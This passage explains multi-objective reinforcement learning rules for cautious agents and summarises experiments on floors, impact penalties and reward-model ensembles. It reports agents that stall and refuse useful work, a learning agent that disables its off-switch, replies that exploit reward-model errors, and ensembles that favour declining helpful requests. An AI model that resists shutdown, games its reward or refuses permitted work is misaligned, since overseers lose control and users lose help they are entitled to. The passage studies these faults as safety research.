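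Repeated exceptions can leave the rule with no effect. If each exception becomes the starting point for the next, five exceptions of 1 point lower a floor from −2 to −7. The council can prevent this by restoring the old floor after every exception and counting the loss against the objective's cumulative budget.

Developers will also learn when exceptions are likely. Suppose a developer has one design that would pass and earn $1 million, and another that would fail but earn $3 million with an exception. If submitting only the second gives a better than one-in-three chance of an exception, the developer can expect to earn more by withholding the first and letting the council believe that nothing passes. The council can commission its own design before it concludes that no design passes. It should also publish how often it grants exceptions. If it grants them in half of its decisions, the real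 floor is lower than the official one, and the council would do better to lower the official floor openly and enforce it.

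## Training a learning agent to follow such a rule

A council can enforce its floors and count its exceptions because somebody has scored every scheme before it decides. In reinforcement learning, a software agent has to work out the scores itself by trying actions and learning which ones bring more reward. If it has several objectives, it receives a separate reward for each. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* gives the example of an agent with one objective to make money and another to avoid harming its surroundings. The agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring on each objective, then applies the decision rule to these estimates. It can therefore apply the rule correctly and still break a floor because an estimate is wrong.

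Most of the experiments below use Q-learning. After every action, the agent moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and its best estimate for what follows. It usually takes the action that its rule ranks first, but sometimes it explores by taking another, because otherwise it might never discover that an estimate was wrong. Designers usually make exploration rarer as training goes on.

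### Small errors near a floor

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, use a simulated trading mission. The agent flies a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment, and it can make each leg directly, indirectly or by teleport. The floor is an 88% chance of completing the round trip. Among the plans that pass, the agent should take the fastest. Five of the nine plans are:

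| Outward leg | Return leg | Chance of success | Average time | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 | Yes |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 | Yes |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 | Yes |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 | No |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 | No |

The best plan is to go out directly and return indirectly. If the agent underestimates that plan's chance of success by 3 percentage points, at 87%, it switches to a plan that takes 5.4 units longer. If it overestimates the last plan's chance by 3 points, at 88%, it teleports and violates the floor.

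Accurate estimates don't solve the problem, because the floor applies to the whole journey and the agent chooses one leg at a time. At the second planet, a direct return has a 90% chance of success and is faster than an indirect one, so the agent returns directly. Flying out directly as well would give the round trip only a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of success, so the agent learns to fly out indirectly and ends up with the 19.9 plan. To find the better plan, it would have to choose the safer return leg to compensate for other journeys that fail on the way out, but it can't tell how many do from what it observes at the second planet.

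Ding and colleagues tried changing the rewards, giving the agent statistics about its journeys as a whole, and having it commit to both legs in advance. They report limitations in these methods and stress how badly noisy estimates affect learning.

An agent that has to stay within a cumulative budget needs to remember its past scores. Designers can add the running totals to the agent's description of its situation, but the agent then has much more to learn. With twenty possible totals on each of three objectives, every situation becomes 8,000 situations.

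An agent that learns average scores can choose the wrong plan when each outcome matters separately, as with the two contractors' coin toss. Suppose an agent can reach a junction where two plans are equally good under maximin, one scoring (+4, 0) and the other (0, +4). If it chooses between them at random, its estimate for reaching the junction settles near the average, (+2, +2), whose lowest score is 2. The agent then prefers the junction to a plan that scores (+1, +1), even though every visit to the junction ends with a lowest score of 0.

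Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call this value function interference in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They use a different rule, under which averaging makes the best first step look worse than it is. In their test, always breaking ties the same way cut the number of runs that ended with the worse plan by 1,493, almost 30% of all runs. Some runs still failed, probably because the agent's preferred action kept changing as it learned.

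### Scores that are too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions because it uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The higher of the two estimates then averages 0.5.

If an agent overestimates every action by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly. But a floor can admit actions it should reject, because adding 4 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the floor by 4. The agent would estimate the dam's −6 on ecology as −2, which meets a floor of −2.

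Maximin's ranking stays the same if the error is the same for every option, including doing nothing. But the ranking can change if the agent knows that doing nothing scores exactly 0 and overestimates only the schemes. With farmland on the list, an overestimate of slightly more than 1 point makes the wetlands look better than doing nothing.

Vamplew and colleagues measured this sensitivity with ten plans for a submarine that hunts for treasure, where collecting more treasure takes longer. For each of three rules, they drew 1,000 random settings, added an overestimate to the known scores and counted the wrong choices. When they added the same amount to every score, the weighted sum led to no wrong choices. Thresholded ordering led to many even with a small overestimate, and nearly all its choices were wrong with a large one. The number for the Chebyshev distance fell between the two. When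 the overestimate varied from plan to plan, the weighted sum also led to wrong choices, but fewer than thresholded ordering.

One plan collects 18.5 units of treasure in 14 units of time. With a time limit of 13, it ranks eighth of the ten plans. If the agent overestimates the plan's score on time by 2.5, the plan appears to take only 11.5 units and ranks first. The experiment shows how a given error affects each rule, but it didn't involve training an agent, so it doesn't show how large the errors would be in practice. A designer can raise the floor to allow for overestimates, but the extra margin also rules out some acceptable actions whose scores the agent has estimated correctly.

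### Agents that stop working

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) trained agents to finish a task without disturbing their surroundings. They used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, to test several rules based on thresholded ordering. One rule puts the impact score first and sets a threshold only for it. Another sets thresholds for both the impact and task scores, and once the agent reaches them, it maximises the scores without a cap.

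The agent's impact score depends on how far the world is from its starting state. The agent loses a point for dropping a bottle and regains it by picking the bottle up. This rewards the agent for repairing damage without the designers having to list every kind of harm. The designers also keep a performance score, which isn't given to the agent, to record whether it behaved as they wanted.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas later used four of these gridworlds to compare thresholded ordering with their soft maximin rules:

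- **Breakable bottles.** The agent carries two bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. If it holds both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square in between, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- **Unbreakable bottles.** The agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Doors.** The short route passes through doors that the agent should close behind it. Leaving them open saves two moves.
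- **Sokoban.** A box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quicker, but the agent can't get it out again.

In the breakable-bottles task, agents using thresholded ordering sometimes stopped making progress. Suppose the agent has picked up both bottles. It has three squares to cross, so its chance of dropping one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and its expected impact score for finishing is about −0.27. If the threshold is −0.1, standing still meets it but finishing doesn't. Standing still loses a point of task reward at every step, but the rule uses task reward only to break ties on impact. The agent also can't put a bottle down, so it stays where it is.

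Carrying one bottle at a time would avoid the problem. Smith and colleagues attribute the stalling to exploration, which leads the agent into the position with two bottles. As the agent explores less, it reaches that position less often. In some runs, its task score stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with the SFELLA agent's until around episode 4,000.

Some learning methods also count the agent's own random moves when they estimate risk. If an exploring agent wanders over nine squares instead of three while holding both bottles, its chance of dropping one is about 61%. Finishing the task then looks more dangerous than it is for an agent that walks straight there.

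A threshold can also stop an agent from reaching its goal when nothing on the way is dangerous. Tercan and Prabhu show this in a small maze where the first objective is to reach the exit and the second is to avoid bad squares. Suppose the exit is worth 100 points, the threshold is 100, and the agent discounts later rewards by 10% a step. Only the final step into the exit meets the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent tries to reach 100, so it takes the shortest route and ignores the bad squares.

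If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, every action after which it can still reach the exit is worth 100. All these actions meet the threshold, so the agent picks whichever best avoids the bad squares, and it may never leave the maze. This problem doesn't arise if the second objective also gives the agent a reason to finish, for example by penalising time.

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. At each update, it looks for a change that improves the most important objective still below its threshold without lowering any objective ranked above it. It can also require the change to improve those higher-ranked objectives slightly, because a change that looks neutral may lower them once the agent takes a full-sized step.

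In one maze where the first objective was to avoid bad squares, 7 of 10 training runs produced an agent that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another, where the first objective was to reach the exit, 4 of 10 did. A designer would therefore need to train several agents and test each one. Training can also stall, because the method stops if no change satisfies all its conditions.

### Replacing the threshold with a curve

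Smith and colleagues expected their soft rules to learn faster, because a curve responds to every change in a score and a threshold responds to none on one side. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, then tested it for another 100, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The table gives average performance scores with the original rewards:

| Task | Weighted sum, training | Thresholded, training | SFELLA, training | Weighted sum, after | Thresholded, after | SFELLA, after |
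|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |

SFELLA scored higher than thresholded ordering during training in three tasks and matched it or came very close after training. The training score matters when an agent has to learn in the real world, where its mistakes do real damage. In Sokoban, however, SFELLA usually ended with the box in the corner. A run that takes the safe route scores 40 and one that leaves the box in the corner scores −4, so SFELLA's average of 4.36 corresponds to about one safe run in five.

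They then multiplied either the task reward or the impact reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They report that SFELLA did better than thresholded ordering in 5 of the 16 settings with a rescaled impact reward and worse in 2, though their table marks it as better in 6. In the 16 settings with a rescaled task reward, the table marks SFELLA as better in 10 and worse in 5. Some of these differences are statistically clear but tiny, such as 10.92 against 10.72 in Sokoban with the impact reward multiplied by 10.

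SFELLA's failure in Sokoban depended on scale, as did its choice among the flood schemes. When the task reward was divided by 100, or the impact reward multiplied by 10, SFELLA took the safe route after training and scored 40. Thresholded ordering did well with the original rewards partly because its threshold suited them, so the designer still has to choose a scale with either rule.

With the impact reward multiplied by 100, the weighted sum scored 36, 43.62, 43 and 40 after training in the four tasks. Thresholded ordering scored almost exactly the same with the original rewards, and the weighted sum did slightly better during training in all four tasks. These results show that an agent needs to give impact enough importance, but they don't show that it needs a floor or a curve to do so. The case for both conservative rules still depends on the problems of unknown weights and unlimited gains.

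A second experiment rounded SFELLA's scores before applying the curve, to test whether continuous feedback explains its faster learning. In the breakable-bottles task, its average during training was 6.61 with impact scores rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 with rounding to the nearest whole point, and 1.39 with rounding to the nearest 100. This supports the idea that continuous feedback helps. Rounding the task scores to the nearest 100 lowered the average to −40.38, but that is a poor test because it removes almost all the information the agent needs about the task.

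SEBA did badly because the environments gave back a point when the agent repaired damage, and SEBA can't use safety scores above zero. A designer therefore has to check that an agent's rewards measure harm in a way that fits its decision rule.

The third experiment tested whether a soft rule would still respond to a large gain. The agent moved between squares that supplied food, drink or gold. Collecting food used up drink, collecting drink used up a little food, and collecting gold used up both, but nothing used up gold. Smith and colleagues raised the value of each visit to the gold square from 0.1 to 1.6. They recorded the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps and averaged the results over ten runs.

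They report that, at the highest value, the SFELLA agent spent 258 steps on gold, against 40 for the MORE agent. They also give a difference of 413.4 in gold collected, which at 1.6 gold per step is 258.4 steps, so 258 may be the gap between the agents rather than SFELLA's own total. The SFELLA agent ended with slightly less food and drink.

The MORE agent visited gold most often when a visit was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often when it was worth more. Further gold soon adds almost nothing to its total, while each visit still leaves it with less food and drink. A designer who wants a cautious agent to respond to unusually good opportunities has a reason to prefer SFELLA, despite its weaker protection against harm.

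### Protecting goals that nobody listed

These agents protect only what their impact reward measures. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method that doesn't require a good list. Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which designers can generate at random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Its reward for action a in situation s is

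R(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|] ÷ [sum over i of Q_i(s, nothing)]

where R is the task reward, Q_i is the total the agent could go on to collect if it pursued auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, and the agent could collect 10 points on it after doing nothing but only 6 after pushing a crate into a corner. The penalty is λ × 4 ÷ 10. With λ at 0.67, pushing the crate costs about 0.27 points of reward.

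Random goals can help because an irreversible change affects many goals at once. A wedged crate interferes with any goal that involves moving the crate or standing in that corner, so the agent may avoid wedging it even if no auxiliary goal is specifically about crates. In one of the test worlds, five random goals were enough.

The method subtracts the sum of its penalties from the task reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of damage. It penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost every goal. If it penalised only losses, the agent would receive no penalty for disabling its off-switch.

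Turner and colleagues tested a learning version and a planning version that had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead:

| What the agent should do | Ordinary Q-learning | Learning version | Planning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without wedging a crate | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Leave its off-switch alone | Fails | Fails | Passes |
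| Rescue a vase and not put it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Let a moving pallet reach a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The learning version disables the off-switch because it compares actions only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with later points discounted by 0.4% a step. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 ÷ 0.004 = 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is therefore only 1 point, although being switched off would lose the agent about 250. The planning version looks far enough ahead to include the shutdown in its comparison.

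A strong enough penalty stops the agent from doing useful work. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more reward on any auxiliary goal. The fraction in the formula then equals 1, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is 1.2, finishing scores −0.2, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The learning version left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no value of λ made it both safe in the off-switch task and useful in tasks that end at a goal.

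### Training language models on the lowest score

Developers of language models can use a similar idea. They often train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate a reply, and then train the language model to produce replies that score well. This also rewards replies that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. To make those mistakes harder to exploit, a developer can train several reward models and give each reply the lowest score it receives from any of them.

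Suppose three reward models score a careful reply 6, 7 and 6, and a flattering but empty one 10, 9 and 2. The flattering reply has the higher average, 7 against about 6.3, but training on the lowest score favours the careful reply, because its minimum is 6 and the flattering reply's is 2.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested cautious combinations of this kind, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When the system chose the best of many candidate replies, cautious scoring almost eliminated the loss of quality from exploiting errors and improved results by up to 70%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that using several reward models reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models often had the same flaws. If all the models overrate long replies, for example, the lowest score will also be too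 high. Combining reward models that differed from the start of their training worked better than combining ones that differed only in the final stage.

Adding reward models can also make the system too cautious. Suppose a helpful reply is really worth 5 points, and each reward model's error has a standard deviation of 2. A reply that declines to answer is worth 1 point, and the models nearly agree about it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected lowest scores are:

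| Reward models | Helpful reply | Declining to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With 50 models, declining to answer scores higher than the helpful reply, even though the helpful reply is worth five times as much. Each extra measurement, like each near-copy of an objective in the town example, is another chance for a good option to get a bad score. A developer can reduce this effect by averaging the scores and subtracting a penalty for disagreement between models, but then has to choose the size of the penalty.

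Different reward models can also represent different groups of people. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues used such models to train a language model to raise the average score of whichever group was worst off. They report that its win rate with minority groups, the share of comparisons in which it produced the preferred reply, rose by more than 33% without worse results for the majority. This was a favorable case because some replies could serve both groups. If two groups want opposite things, as the anglers and boat owners do, no training method can satisfy both with the same reply.

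Comparing the groups' scores also requires a common scale. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of replies, which show only the differences between scores. One group's model would fit its choices equally well if every score were 10 points higher, but that group would then almost never count as the worst off. The developer can set a common zero by scoring a standard reply as 0 for every group. The standard reply then serves as the status quo, and the developer's choice of reply affects the result, just as the choice of baseline did for the river.

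The models in these studies were much smaller than the ones companies now deploy, and the main results measure overall quality or win rates. A developer worried about paralysis would also need to measure how many acceptable requests the model stops fulfilling after training.

### Reading the small tests and spotting paralysis

Gridworlds are more useful for finding faults than for establishing safety. A designer can list every plan and check whether the agent found the best one. If the agent gets stuck between two ends of a corridor, the designer can find the cause and has little reason to expect the same rule to work better in a city. But an agent that passes these tests has handled only a few situations and two or three objectives, with a measure of harm that the designer could compute exactly.

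Noise is probably worse in larger systems. A gridworld agent can keep a separate estimate for every situation, while a large system has to use a neural network to estimate the values of situations it has never seen. Vamplew and colleagues point to research showing that such networks often change which action they rank first, which could make value function interference worse. Long lists of objectives, where maximin is most likely to permit nothing, are also largely untested here.

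A designer can watch for paralysis during training:

1. Count the episodes that run out of time. An agent that stands still may have a perfect impact score, so the task score and the impact score belong side by side.

2. Look at individual runs as well as the average. Only some of the thresholded agents stalled with the bottles, and an average would make a few stuck agents look like slightly slower learning in all of them.

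3. Put the agent directly into difficult positions, such as holding both bottles. Late in training it may avoid these positions without having learned how to get out of them.

4. Record how many actions have estimated scores close to a floor. If the agent's choice changes when the designer shifts the estimates by their usual error, the floor is responding largely to noise.

5. Vary the strength of the penalty, or the number of reward models, and find the point where useful work stops. A setting just short of that point leaves no room for error.

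6. Run a weighted sum alongside the conservative rule. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the sum would choose an action, the conservative rule vetoes it, and no other usable plan remains. If both rules favour doing nothing, they see no need to ask.

With farmland on the list, the dam is best by the sum and doing nothing is best by maximin, so the town meets the last check's conditions for asking.
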